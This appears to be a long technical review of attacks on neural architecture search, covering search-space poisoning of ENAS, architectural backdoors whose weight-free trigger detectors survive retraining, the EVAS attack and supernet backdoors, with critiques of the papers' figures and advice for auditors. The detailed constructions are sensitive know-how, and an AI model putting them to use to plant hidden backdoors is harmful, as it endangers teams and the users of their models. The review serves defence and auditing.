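chance of a given bad operation, counting all its copies = q ÷ (|S| + q|P|)

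If the search space contains six original operations and 300 copies of one bad operation, the controller starts with a 98% chance (300/306) of drawing the bad operation at each layer.

The table gives the test error for each set, with the total number of added entries in brackets. The search with nothing added had an error of 25.33%.

| Added operations | Fewest copies | More | More still | Most copies |
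|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 27.28% (6) | 40.87% (36) | 55.29% (120) | 69.19% (300) |
| Transposed convolutions | 24.25% (2) | 34.78% (12) | 37.05% (40) | 65.41% (100) |
| Dropout | 34.68% (6) | 50.61% (36) | 73.70% (120) | 82.07% (300) |
| All of them | 31.81% (4) | 41.81% (24) | 65.55% (80) | 64.64% (200) |

Small doses did little harm. With one copy of each transposed convolution added, the error was about one point lower than with nothing added. Six identity operations took up half of the list but raised the error by only two points. With 300 copies of dropout, the error reached 82.07%, and the search was close to useless.

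Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to weight sharing, citing the findings of Yu and colleagues. That is plausible, but they never ran the same attack on a search without shared weights, and the number of copies alone could explain much of the effect. The controller has to learn about each copy separately. Even if it made every good operation ten times as likely as any single copy of dropout, the 300 copies together would still fill 83% of the layers. The extra copies also reduce how much training the good operations get. At the start, each good operation is used for about one batch of images in 306 instead of one in six, so it gets roughly a fiftieth of its usual training and performs badly when the controller tries it.

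### Two operations that broke the search

Anyone would notice 300 copies of the same layer in a list, and the three researchers called that ratio unreasonable. Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021) cut the number of additions to two in a follow-up, *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*. They used a dropout layer that erases its entire input and a convolution stretched over a very wide area. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 90.0%, the same as guessing at random among its ten classes. The AAAI conference published the work in 2022 as a two-page student abstract.

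Each operation was much less destructive without the other. Six copies of the erasing dropout layer gave 37.60% error, and six copies of the stretched convolution gave 42.87%. Saxena and colleagues say that erasing all the information can produce "catastrophic values", such as zero or not-a-number (NaN), which a computer uses to mark a calculation that has no valid result. Almost any arithmetic involving NaN gives NaN again, so it spreads.

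Weight sharing probably spread the invalid numbers. Suppose one sampled network produces them and the training step writes them into the weights of its 12 blocks. If all 12 hold weights and there are eight operations on the list, the next network drawn at random has about an 80% chance of using at least one of those blocks. That network then also produces invalid numbers, and training writes them into its other blocks. Soon every network does no better than chance and earns the same reward, so the controller has nothing to learn from. This would explain why the error rose so quickly during training.

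Unlike the flood of copies, this attack succeeds by corrupting the weights the search relies on, so it matters little whether the controller would eventually have learned to avoid the two operations. It is also easy to detect, since a program can check for invalid numbers and stop the run.

### How far to trust the ENAS results

The two papers differ on how well ENAS performs without an attack. The follow-up reports a baseline error of 19.8% in its main text but 25.33% in its supplement. The supplement's figure matches the first paper's to two decimal places, although the first paper lists a single random seed and the follow-up reports averages of three runs. The supplement may have reused the first paper's figure.

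The discrepancy of 5.5 points is larger than several of the effects in the experiments. In the follow-up, three copies of each transposed convolution gave an error of 22.43%, which is between the two baselines. An auditor can rely on the jumps to 65% or more, but not on differences of a few points.

The papers are also inconsistent about the original list of operations. Both name five, including the identity operation, which the researchers also used as a poison. But the follow-up describes 300 bad operations as 50 for each good one, which implies six good ones. *QENAS*, a later report by Wu and Jain, two of the same researchers, lists six operations for its experiments. These match the original ENAS method and don't include identity. Six is therefore more likely, and the probabilities above use it.

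These error figures probably come from networks that were still running on shared weights. ENAS normally ends by retraining the chosen network from scratch, but neither paper mentions this step, and the original ENAS network had an error of 4.23% after retraining, far below either baseline here. If the networks were not retrained, the 90.0% error may largely reflect ruined weights, which retraining would replace. The chosen network could still perform badly after retraining, because the example network in the follow-up contains some of the harmful operations, but nobody measured how badly.

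All the experiments used one search method and reported results for one collection of photographs. A team that got the most dramatic results, 82% or 90% error, would know at once that the search had failed, so it would lose some computing time but not deploy a bad model. A more worrying sabotaging operation would produce something closer to what Zela and colleagues found, a network that works but is a few percentage points worse than it should be.

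### A different controller

Wu and Jain tried to build a controller that would resist these attacks. In a report for a university course, they replaced the ENAS controller with Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward each choice has brought. For every pair of operations, their table records the best accuracy (or, in another version, the worst) of any network that contained both. The controller then favours operations with high entries. One variant used the table only to choose operations, and another also used it to choose the connections between layers.

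The researchers first tried to defend against the two-operation attack but failed, even when they reset the shared weights each time invalid numbers corrupted them. They then switched to a much milder test, adding a single copy of the erasing dropout layer to the six original operations.

The standard ENAS controller performed well, with a test error of 24.87%. The four versions of the Q-learning controller did much worse, with errors between 42.92% and 56.97%. Their only advantage was speed, and the fastest version trained the shared weights about twice as quickly.

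Wu and Jain ran all their experiments with the dropout layer present, so there is no figure for a Q-learning controller on a clean list. Their results therefore can't show whether Q-learning is more vulnerable to poisoning or is simply a poor controller. The result for standard ENAS is more useful because it suggests that the controller can cope with one thoroughly bad operation, as long as the operation doesn't corrupt the weights.

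### Poisoned images instead of poisoned operations

An attacker who can't change the list of operations might try to manipulate the search through its training images. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on DARTS with CIFAR-10. The simulated attacker knew exactly how the search worked and imperceptibly altered up to 10% of the images to push DARTS away from convolutions. The researchers then retrained each resulting network on clean images, so that any loss of accuracy would come from the architecture.

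Poisoning the images hardly reduced accuracy. The networks averaged 97.20% without an attack and between 97.03% and 97.26% with poisoned images. Adding random noise to the images had about the same effect. Giving random wrong labels to 5% of the images, however, lowered the average to 96.20%. That is worse than the 96.88% that Coalson and colleagues got by picking networks at random, so a team with such labels would have gained nothing from its search.

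They suggest that the attack failed partly because it worked against the purpose of the search. The altered images favoured useless operations, but at least 90% of the images were clean and favoured useful ones. A dormant component does its ordinary work well, so clean images do not steer the search away from it.

The search space also limits what poisoned images can achieve. Coalson and colleagues reversed the goal of DARTS so that it searched for the worst network it could build from its standard operations. That network's main cell had no convolutions and consisted almost entirely of pooling, yet such networks averaged 93.46% accuracy. A contributor can add a worse operation to the search space, which someone who can only alter images cannot do.

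The Noise experiment is a fairer comparison for these results than the ENAS attacks, because it also used DARTS on CIFAR-10 and retrained the networks before testing them. Those networks averaged 93.05% accuracy, slightly below the worst that Coalson and colleagues could build from the standard operations. However, DARTS had only one alternative to Noise in that experiment, and nobody has reported how often it would choose Noise from a list that also contained its usual eight operations.

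## Layers with a hidden trigger that survives training

An ENAS or DARTS search ends with retraining that replaces all of the network's learned weights. But some operations, such as max pooling, have no learned weights, so retraining doesn't change how they work. Hidden behaviour built from fixed operations like these can survive a complete reset of the weights.

In the 12-layer example, the contributed operation g works like an ordinary convolution f until the trigger appears, and then it switches to a hidden behaviour h. Let d be a detector that gives 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The whole operation is then

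g(x) = (1 − d(x)) × f(x) + d(x) × h(x)

Only f needs learned weights. On ordinary images d(x) is 0, so the second term disappears and the team trains a normal convolution. Resetting the weights and retraining changes f but leaves d and h as the contributor wrote them.

Writing d is the hard part because the contributor has to finish it before the network has any trained weights, and d has to recognise the trigger in whatever data reaches that layer.

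### The first architectural backdoor

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a detector can work inside a complete network. The attacker supplies the network's definition, uses only common components, and cannot control the weights once the user starts training.

The attack alters a pooling layer between the convolutions and the final decision layers. This layer normally receives only the convolutions' output, but the altered version also receives the input image directly. It runs a small fixed detector on the image and adds the result to its normal output. The result is roughly zero unless the image contains the trigger, in which case it is large enough to outweigh the contribution from the convolutions.

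The first detector looked for a small white square, but ordinary white areas in photographs could also set it off. The improved version used a 3×3 checkerboard in the corner of the image as the trigger. It measured bright and dark pixels separately and multiplied the results, so it responded strongly only where a small region contained both.

False alarms matter because training can correct for them. If the detector fires on many training images, the numbers it adds cause mistakes, and training changes the weights to reduce those mistakes. In some of the designs that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried, the network could learn a second function equal to the backdoor and subtract it. If the detector never fires during training, it causes no mistakes for training to correct.

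### Three requirements for surviving retraining

The researchers drew three requirements from these experiments. One is a path from the input to the output that training cannot cancel. In the preprint, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2022) required a path with no learned weights. The 2023 version allows learned layers at the output end, because their own design feeds into such layers and still works as long as false alarms are rare. It makes no such allowance at the input end, where the detector consistently failed when it worked on features from inside the network instead of on the image itself.

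The detector also has to work without learned weights. A learned detector would disappear when the team reset the weights, and training on the team's own images would not restore it because none of them contains the trigger.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also needs the network's structure to treat the classes differently. In an ordinary classifier, only the trained weights distinguish the output for "frog" from the output for "truck", and the attacker doesn't know those weights in advance. A disturbance in the middle of the network therefore pushes the answer towards a class that depends on the training run.

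The preprint described the design as unable to target a chosen class. For the published paper, the researchers also tried connecting the detector to a single output. After the network was retrained from scratch, it assigned triggered images to the chosen class 100% of the time, whichever class they had picked. However, an output layer that treats one class differently is much easier to notice, so they concentrated on the version without a chosen class.

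Some attackers don't need to choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. Suppose the team's classifier sorts uploaded pictures into many classes and blocks the pictures in only a few of those classes. A trigger that forces every picture into the same arbitrary class will probably let banned pictures through. If the only classes are "banned" and "allowed", the trigger could just as easily force "banned", and the attacker would have to upload a test picture to find out.

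### Results before and after retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with two older kinds, one planted through poisoned training data and one through hand-altered weights. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when the user runs the attacker's trained model as it is:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
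| Hand-altered weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 10.0% is no better than guessing. The figures are a best case for the attacker because the researchers trained each kind of model 50 times and, among those with a clean accuracy of at least 75%, kept the one whose accuracy fell by the largest factor when they added the trigger. They did not retrain the models for this table, so the results are not evidence that the backdoor survives a reset.

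That evidence comes from two other tests. In one, the user took a model trained on German traffic signs and trained it further on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The architectural backdoor remained, while the backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly and the one from altered weights disappeared after a single pass through the images.

The other test is closer to the last stage of an architecture search. The researchers took models with each kind of backdoor, replaced all the weights with random ones, and trained the models to recognise 12 celebrities from the IMDB-Wiki face collection, repeating this 50 times for each attack. After retraining, the trigger affected models with the two older backdoors no more than it affected a clean one. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is about 8% if the 12 celebrities are equally common. The paper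 describes the drop as eightfold in one place and tenfold in another. In its published examples, the retrained model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith.

The backdoor modestly reduced performance on ordinary faces. In one of the four examples, the backdoored model had 37% confidence in the right name, compared with 91% for the untouched model. A search that compares candidates on ordinary images could penalise a layer for a drop like that.

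Childress and colleagues give two other figures for this research in their survey, and neither is safe to repeat. They credit the 2023 paper with a test in which removing the hidden branch cut the attack success rate from 100% to 2%, but neither the preprint nor the published version reports such a test. They also credit later work by Langford and colleagues with a 96.2% success rate after retraining on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, but the 2024 version of that work did its main experiments on CIFAR-10 and its evaluation includes no ImageNet retraining.

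### Arbitrary triggers and a guarantee

The original design could detect only a checkerboard, it fired only some of the time, and training could disable it. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues set out to remove these limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Some of them had also worked on the original design.

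They built the detector from logic gates, the simple yes-or-no circuits that make up a computer chip. One kind of gate is enough to construct any logical rule, so a detector built from it can test for any pattern the attacker chooses. They imitated this gate with standard operations that have no learned weights. Their program found 1,067 exact ways to build it from just four operations, so a list of forbidden constructions would be hard to complete.

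The guarantee follows from a short piece of algebra. Let C(x) be the list of class scores that the whole network produces for an image x, and let d(x) again be 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. The altered network produces

C*(x) = C(x) × (1 − d(x))

Without the trigger, this is the original network. With the trigger, every score is zero, so all classes tie. This holds for any weights in C, so retraining cannot change it.

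The same factor also makes every weight's gradient zero for a triggered image, so the network cannot learn from such images. A team that discovered the trigger could not fix the network by retraining it on correctly labelled triggered images, and would have to remove the detector instead.

Langford and colleagues also tested directly whether a hidden detector affects ordinary training. They fixed all the random choices and trained models with and without a backdoor. When the detector was perfect, the trained weights were identical bit for bit. This supports the argument that a search that scores only accuracy on ordinary images has no basis for rejecting such an operation.

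Imperfect detectors, which give a small signal even without the trigger, leave some evidence. Training produced different weights, and accuracy was up to two percentage points lower when the average false signal was a tenth of a full detection. Two points is more than the average gap between ENAS networks and random ones in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, so a search with reliable scores might well avoid such an operation. A person looking at the finished model would probably miss the loss because they would have no clean version to compare it with.

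### Twelve ways to build one

The researchers sorted these backdoors into twelve types by combining three choices:

- **How the layer recognises the trigger.** It can compare the input with constants stored in the network, or use only operations such as pooling and avoid stored constants.
- **How the signal travels.** It can take a separate path around the network's normal computation, share the normal path, or alternate between the two with several partial detectors along the way.
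- **What the attacker wants.** The aim can be a chosen class or just a wrong answer.

These options combine into twelve types (2 × 3 × 2). Langford and colleagues built all twelve and trained each on CIFAR-10. Every type had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy. They used the checkerboard trigger throughout for compatibility with the earlier work, so the claim about arbitrary triggers rests on the construction, not on tests with many patterns.

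Eleven of the types made the network 3.5% to 8% slower, while the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower. A search that also scores speed would therefore penalize most types only slightly.

In a poisoned search space, a self-contained layer is a more likely threat than a backdoor made of several partial detectors, which works only if all the parts are present in compatible places. An attacker who edits a complete network can arrange that, but one who contributes a single operation has to leave the arrangement to the search.

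Childress and colleagues say they adapted their survey's 12 categories from the paper by Langford and colleagues, but the categories differ from the 12 types that Langford and colleagues built and tested. The survey mostly sorts attacks by how the attacker gains access, and its "Poisoned Search Space" category is not among those types.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) notes that the practical harm from altered predictions had remained unclear, and extends earlier work to batching, in which a server processes several inputs together to save time. According to Childress and colleagues, such a backdoor can overwrite, leak or bias another user's result. An image classifier in normal use rarely needs to combine different users' pictures, so an auditor should question any contributed operation that does.

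### What a candidate operation receives

All these designs depend on giving the detector data it can interpret. Langford and colleagues call such data a semantically meaningful representation, meaning that someone can infer properties of the original input from it without knowing the network's weights. They say a typical network has such data in very few places: the raw input, the output, and sometimes the features from an earlier network whose weights are frozen (no longer changed by training).

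A candidate operation in the middle of a network usually receives none of these. Layer 7 in the example receives the output of layer 6, which is a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid records one learned measurement at every position in the image. Training starts from random weights, so the measurements differ from run to run. The fifth grid might respond to vertical edges in one run and green patches in the next.

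Two training runs that learn the same filters can store them in different orders. A layer with 32 filters has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, possible orders, and ordinary training favours none of them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues observed that filters swap places even when a network retrains on the same images. A contributor who writes a detector for layer 7 therefore doesn't know what the trigger will look like when it reaches that layer.

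An experiment on defences supports this. Langford and colleagues wrapped backdoored models in two small learned layers, one before the input and one after the output. Training gave these layers weights that the attacker could not predict, which distorted the trigger before it reached the detector. They call the result effective in one passage and say in another that it partially disables the backdoor. In the example, layer 7 can have up to six learned layers in front of it, so the distortion should be greater, though this is an inference from experiments on fixed networks.

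The layers after the operation offer much less protection. Suppose layer 7 did recognise the trigger and replaced its whole output with zeros. The example network is a single chain, so layers 8 to 12 would receive only zeros. They would give the same answer for every triggered image, and no set of weights could recover the lost information. In a network with parallel routes, some information would bypass layer 7, and the damage might be smaller.

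The contributor can't tell which values at layer 7 will make the later layers output "frog", so a candidate operation in the middle of a network is better suited to causing wrong predictions than to forcing a particular class.

### Where that protection fails

The clearest exception is layer 1, where the contributed operation would receive the raw image, as the detector did in the original design. With six equally likely operations, the search places the contributed one there in about 17% of networks. That is far below the 89% chance that the operation appears somewhere in the network, but still high.

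Later layers can be risky too, because some standard operations have no learned weights. If layer 1 is pooling, layer 2 receives a coarser copy of the image that a contributor could predict in advance. Two of the six operations in the example are pooling, so there is a one in four chance that the first non-pooling layer is the contributed operation, which would then receive the image without any learned processing. Pooling would blur a fine checkerboard, so not every trigger would survive it. Pass-through operations in a search space create the same problem without blurring the image.

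A team can remove this exposure by putting an ordinary convolution, which the search cannot change, before all the searchable layers. Some networks already start this way. The experiment with learned outer layers suggests that such a convolution would make a hidden detector less reliable, though one convolution gives less protection than the six in that experiment.

Some search spaces deliberately pass the raw input to later layers. An operation might take the original image as a second input, perhaps to recover fine detail, or the search might be able to connect the input to any layer. Either arrangement recreates the direct path of the original design, even at layer 7. The auditor should therefore check what each position in the network can receive, as well as read the list of operations. A contributed operation's code can also bypass the inputs the search provides, by storing data outside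 the layer or fetching it from elsewhere in the program, which undermines any argument based on the layer's position.

Frozen features are another exception. To save training time, a team may run its images through a public pretrained network and search only for the layers on top. The contributor can download the same network, run triggered images through it and measure exactly what reaches the first searchable layer. The attack by Briglia and colleagues on models for images and text needed this sort of measurement.

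The output also has a fixed meaning, because each position in the list of scores stands for the same class after every retraining. Langford and colleagues built a backdoor that reads only these scores and responds when an image shows features common to three particular classes. A search gives its candidate layers access to the scores only if it chooses the final layer as well as the middle ones.

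It is less clear whether a detector could work on ordinary learned features. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that they consistently failed to recognise a particular small pattern this way, but a detector might still pick up a cruder property. Input values far outside the normal range, for example, are likely to produce unusual numbers in many layers, whatever the weights are. The software that feeds images to the classifier can block such inputs by rejecting any pixel value outside the permitted range.

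The protection also assumes that the contributor never gets access to the trained network. If the team publishes the weights, an attacker can study how the network processes images and search for an input that sets off the detector at layer 7. The attacker would then be finding a trigger after training rather than planning it in advance, and such a trigger might not exist.

### An attempt to find backdoors with DARTS

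Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to get an architecture search to produce a backdoor from standard operations, without planting a detector. They changed the goal of DARTS to finding networks that did well on ordinary images of handwritten digits but worse on images containing a trigger. They trained the weights only on the normal task, so any sensitivity to the trigger had to come from the architecture.

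The search made some progress towards this goal, but the effect was too small to change the predictions meaningfully or significantly reduce accuracy on triggered images. When the researchers trained the resulting networks further, the backdoor disappeared within a few passes through the data. The only backdoors that survived relied on impossible images, such as ones with negative pixel values where the real data had only positive ones.

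The researchers blame the search space, which they think lacks the complex connections that a backdoor needs. That fits their own requirements, since the standard list contains no ready-made detector for a checkerboard. However, the goal they printed is the error on triggered images minus the error on ordinary ones, and they say that it becomes negative when the trigger makes the model worse. By that formula, it would become positive. This is most likely a misprint, but if the search really minimised the printed formula, it would have favoured networks that do better with the trigger, and its failure would mean little.

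Even without that doubt, the test is better evidence about clean search spaces than about poisoned ones. Its attacker controlled the goal of the search but could use only the standard operations, whereas a malicious contributor can't control the goal but can add the missing detector, already built, to the list of operations. The standard operations can't be considered entirely safe either, because Langford and colleagues note that Pang and colleagues have since used a search to find architectural backdoors.

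## Risky architectures built from harmless components

Suppose the team drops the contributed operation and searches with only the five standard ones, and an engineer has read the code for each and found nothing wrong. The finished network can still be unusually easy to attack, because a weakness can come from the way ordinary operations are combined. An audit that examines components one at a time can't find such a weakness.

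*The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2023) provides the main evidence, an attack called EVAS. The attacker searches for a network architecture that is easy to attack, then publishes it. Unlike an architecture with a hand-built trigger layer, it contains no trigger detector.

### How EVAS finds a vulnerable network

EVAS searches a small space. The network repeats a module with six internal connections, and each connection gets one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution (which combines the measurements at each position separately), average pooling, a skip connection, or no connection at all. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible architectures.

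The attack doesn't use a fixed trigger such as a checkerboard. The attacker trains a second network, the trigger generator, to produce a different trigger for each image. An architecture suits the attacker if, after normal training, some generator makes this sum small:

error on ordinary images + λ × error in sending triggered images to the attacker's class

The number λ sets the balance between the two goals.

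Measuring this directly would require training a network and a generator for every candidate. EVAS instead uses a quick score based on the neural tangent kernel, a table of numbers that describes how training would change a network's outputs. It connects a generator to an untrained network and measures how small changes to the generator's weights would affect the network's outputs. Training can change these outputs quickly in some ways and only slowly in others, and the score is the fastest rate divided by the slowest.

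A score near 1 means that the generator could learn every kind of alteration at about the same speed, while a high score means that it would learn some of them very slowly. Triggers should therefore be easy to learn for a network with a low score. The method averages over random starting weights, so the score reflects the network's structure rather than one training run.

Pang and colleagues checked the score on 900 random architectures. Low scores correlated with high attack success rates and had little relation to clean accuracy. The evolutionary search repeatedly takes a low-scoring architecture, swaps one of its operations at random, and replaces an old architecture with the new version.

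### Attack success before and after retraining

The researchers compared one EVAS network with two random networks from the same search space and with ResNet18, a widely used hand-designed network. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In the retraining columns, the network was retrained from new random weights, but the attacker kept the old generator.

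| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 81.5% | 64.6% | 61.0% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 | 59.7% | 31.2% | 53.5% | 44.4% |
| Random network 1 | 53.2% | 39.7% | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Random network 2 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 39.2% |

The EVAS network was the most vulnerable in every column, although the search had used only CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.3%, compared with 96.1% for ResNet18 and about 92% for the random networks, so a team could easily mistake it for a sound design.

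The retrained columns matter most to a team that adopts a published architecture, but they are less clear-cut than the headline figures. After retraining, EVAS's lead over ResNet18 grew from 22 to 33 points on CIFAR-10 but was only five points on CIFAR-100, where all four networks kept between 81% and 84% of their original attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, one of the random networks kept 96% of its rate, while EVAS kept 79%. Surviving retraining is therefore not unique to the EVAS network, whose advantage to the attacker is its higher initial rate.

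The retraining test also favours the attacker in one respect, because the attacker and the victim trained on the same images. A real attacker might have to use similar ones.

### The effect of changing one convolution

To find out what made the network vulnerable, Pang and colleagues kept its one skip connection and tried every combination of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions on the other five connections. Attack success rates on these 32 networks ranged from 48.5% to 87.1%, while clean accuracy stayed between 91.7% and 94.7%.

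Replacing one 1×1 convolution with a 3×3 convolution turns the most vulnerable of the 32 networks into the least vulnerable, lowering the rate from 87.1% to 48.5%. But neither size of convolution is risky in general. Averaged over the published figures, the choice at any one of the five positions shifts the rate by less than six points. The 32 networks average 60%, about the same as ResNet18, and only two exceed 70%. An auditor therefore can't turn the result into a rule such as "avoid 1×1 convolutions".

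Some of the variation may be chance. The 32 networks should include the original EVAS network, but none of them has its rate of 81.5%. The only one with the same clean accuracy to two decimal places has a rate of 87.1%. If that is the same network, its rate differed by more than five points between measurements. Pang and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a few points could be chance, though a difference of 39 points is harder to explain that way.

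The paper hypothesises that certain combinations of convolutions create "shortcuts" that recognise trigger patterns. Its abstract calls the mechanism only "possibly explainable" in this way, and the paper leaves the causes to later work.

The EVAS score wouldn't reliably help an auditor detect vulnerable networks either. In a comparison of 25 closely related networks, the EVAS network scored 3.48 and had a success rate of 81.5%. Another network scored 3.68, but its success rate was only 46.8%. The network with the worst score from the attacker's point of view, 32.61, had a success rate of 43.1%. Heat maps of the image areas that influence a network's answer didn't distinguish vulnerable networks from the others.

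### Three defences that failed

Pang and colleagues tried three established defences, all from 2018 or 2019. One was NeuralCleanse. For each class, it looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign images from every other class to that class. It flags a class if the pattern is unusually small, which gives an anomaly score above 2. The attacker's class scored between 0.62 and 0.90 on three image datasets.

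STRIP checks images as they arrive by blending each one with a clean image and measuring how certain the network's answer is, because an ordinary trigger tends to dominate the blend. It scored between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These two results provide little information about the EVAS architecture, because NeuralCleanse and STRIP also missed the attacks when Pang and colleagues used the same kind of generator against ResNet18 and the two random networks. Both tools are designed to detect a single trigger that works on many images, but the generator makes a new trigger for each image.

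Fine-Pruning removes units that the network rarely uses and then trains the rest a little more, without trying to detect an attack. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the attack success rate from 81.5% to 72.6% and clean accuracy by almost four points. The paper says that pruning affected the EVAS network even less than ResNet18, but its figures support this only for CIFAR-100. On the third dataset, small photographs in 120 classes, the attack success rate fell by 23 points for EVAS and 15 for ResNet18.

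Training the finished network further on clean images was no more effective, leaving a rate of 74.4% on CIFAR-10. The later section on checking the architecture that a search returns covers routine tests of a finished model.

### Whether this counts as a backdoor

The generator still succeeded on 59.7% of images against ResNet18, where nobody had planted anything. Small, tailored changes to an image can fool ordinary networks, and a trigger generator is close to an automatic way of making them. So the EVAS network is more vulnerable than usual, but it isn't infected the way a network with a hidden detector is.

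*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) shows that, without assumptions about the data, a backdoor planted in training images is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. An auditor of an EVAS network faces a similar difficulty, because the network contains no foreign component and no sharp line separates a weak design from a malicious one.

The difference in degree can still matter. Suppose the team's classifier screens uploads, and someone tries three different banned pictures. If the attempts are independent and succeed at the retrained CIFAR-10 rates, at least one would get through 67% of the time with ResNet18 and 96% with the EVAS network. Both figures are worrying, and limiting repeated attempts would help whichever network the team uses.

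The attack succeeds more often if the attacker can also tamper with training data. When Pang and colleagues added triggered images equal to 0.01% of the data for further training, the success rate rose to about 100%, with no visible loss of accuracy on clean images. They tested this only on the EVAS network, so it is unclear how much the architecture contributed. A team that uses an architecture from an unknown source has good reason to get its training data from a different source.

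### An attacker who controls only the list of operations

Unlike the EVAS attacker, a contributor to the team's list of candidate layers can't choose what the search optimizes for, because the team runs its own search and has set it to optimize for accuracy.

Selecting for accuracy tends to hinder this attacker. Across the architectures that Pang and colleagues sampled, Kendall's tau between clean accuracy and attack success was −0.390. Assuming no ties, the more accurate of two networks was less vulnerable in about 70% of pairs. A search for accurate networks should therefore tend to avoid the most exploitable ones, although the EVAS network is both fairly accurate and very exploitable.

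The attacker would also have to learn which architecture the search chose before training a generator for it. In the 12-layer example, the five standard operations alone allow 244 million networks. But if the team publishes its design, the attacker can build a copy and train a generator against that. This would work to some extent on any network, as the ResNet18 results show, and the attacker doesn't need to contribute anything to the search space.

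A contributor has more influence in two situations. The first is when the contributed operation is a whole block of several standard steps, as many are, because the block could itself contain a risky combination. The EVAS experiments tested complete networks, so they don't show whether the weakness would persist once a search had placed other layers around such a block. The second is when the contributor supplies the search program. Whoever writes the scoring rule decides which networks are selected, so an auditor should check what the search rewards as well as what it can choose from.

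### Searches that favour attackable networks by accident

A search can also produce vulnerable networks without an attacker. In the earlier study *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang and colleagues compared seven hand-designed networks with networks from ten NAS methods, including random sampling. They trained all the networks in the same way on three image datasets. The searched networks were often more accurate but tended to be easier to attack.

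Searched and hand-made networks differed most clearly under attacks that make small changes to images. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks more than 75% of the time, even when it had to produce the network's least likely answer. The searched networks also tended to be vulnerable on the same images. In one test with 1,000 images, more than 300 led to successful attacks on seven searched networks, while fewer than ten did so on seven hand-made ones.

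With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels replaced at random, the searched networks also lost four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-made networks. Attackers could more easily copy the searched networks' behaviour by sending them queries, plant a backdoor in them through training, and work out whether a particular image was in their training data.

The proposed explanation is that a search saves time by judging candidates before they finish training, which favours networks that learn quickly. Such networks have steady gradients, which make it easier to reduce the error during training but also help attackers who use gradients. Before training, the gradients of the searched networks varied less than a hundredth as much from image to image as those of the hand-made networks. The searched networks also tended to be wide and shallow, with many skip connections, which fits the bias of DARTS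 towards operations that do little.

This evidence is suggestive but doesn't isolate the cause, because the two groups of networks differ in many ways. In several tests, the random networks didn't share the pattern of the other searched networks, even though they were built from the same list of operations. What the search tends to select therefore seems to matter more than the list.

The same explanation doesn't easily apply to EVAS. In the later paper, the researchers also measured how easily each target network itself would train, and this had almost no relation to the trigger generator's success (a tau of 0.100). The EVAS score works because it measures how easily the generator trains. Avoiding fast-learning networks might therefore give a team some protection against the attacks in the 2022 study but none against EVAS.

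Pang and colleagues made the DARTS module deeper and replaced its skip connections with convolutions. Together, these changes reduced the success rate of the harder image attack from 86.7% to 65.6% and of a backdoor planted through training from 99.9% to 84.2%. But the altered networks were more vulnerable to wrong labels, so a team has to decide which attack to prioritize.

### A supernet that misbehaves only in chosen sub-networks

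More recently, *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in supernets that remain in use after the search. Unlike ENAS and DARTS, these systems keep the shared weights so that a device can switch between sub-networks as conditions change. A self-driving car might use a large, accurate sub-network in a storm and a smaller, faster one in sunshine. Training such a supernet can take more than a thousand hours of processor time, so teams have a strong reason to download one instead.

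The simulated attacker supplies a supernet with altered weights. The supernet's operations are standard and their code is clean, but it contains a backdoor that is active only in the sub-networks the attacker has chosen. The same block can therefore contribute to harmful behaviour in one sub-network and behave normally in another.

Shared weights make it hard to confine a backdoor to one sub-network. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a supernet in the usual way, the backdoor spread to nearly every sub-network, so a defender could have found it by testing almost any of them. VillainNet instead trains the target sub-network to respond to the trigger and the others to answer correctly despite it, taking into account how much each one differs from the target.

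In a CIFAR-10 experiment that targeted the smallest sub-network, the trigger worked 99.4% of the time in that sub-network. It worked about 11% of the time in the medium and largest sub-networks, which is close to chance for ten classes. In one experiment with a different supernet, however, the backdoor spread to the largest sub-network and worked there 72.3% of the time. On traffic signs, the success rate in the targeted sub-network ranged from 75.0% to 99.6%.

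A supernet of this kind can contain up to 10¹⁹ sub-networks, too many to test one by one. To estimate how many a defender would have to sample, the researchers drew 1,000 sub-networks from each of 12 poisoned supernets. Between 4 and 67 of each 1,000 showed a detectable effect, so finding one would take 15 to 250 tests on average, depending on the supernet, with a mean of 66 across all 12.

These averages understate the work needed for a dependable audit. If 4 in 1,000 sub-networks reveal the attack, an auditor who tests 250 at random still has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 750 tests.

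Even that is probably optimistic, because Oygenblik and colleagues got these numbers by applying the attacker's own trigger, not by running a backdoor detector. They counted a sub-network as detectable if the trigger's success rate was unusually high compared with a clean supernet. In one experiment, 66 of the 1,000 sampled sub-networks met this standard, although the highest success rate among them was only 8.5%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would be unlikely to notice such a weak effect.

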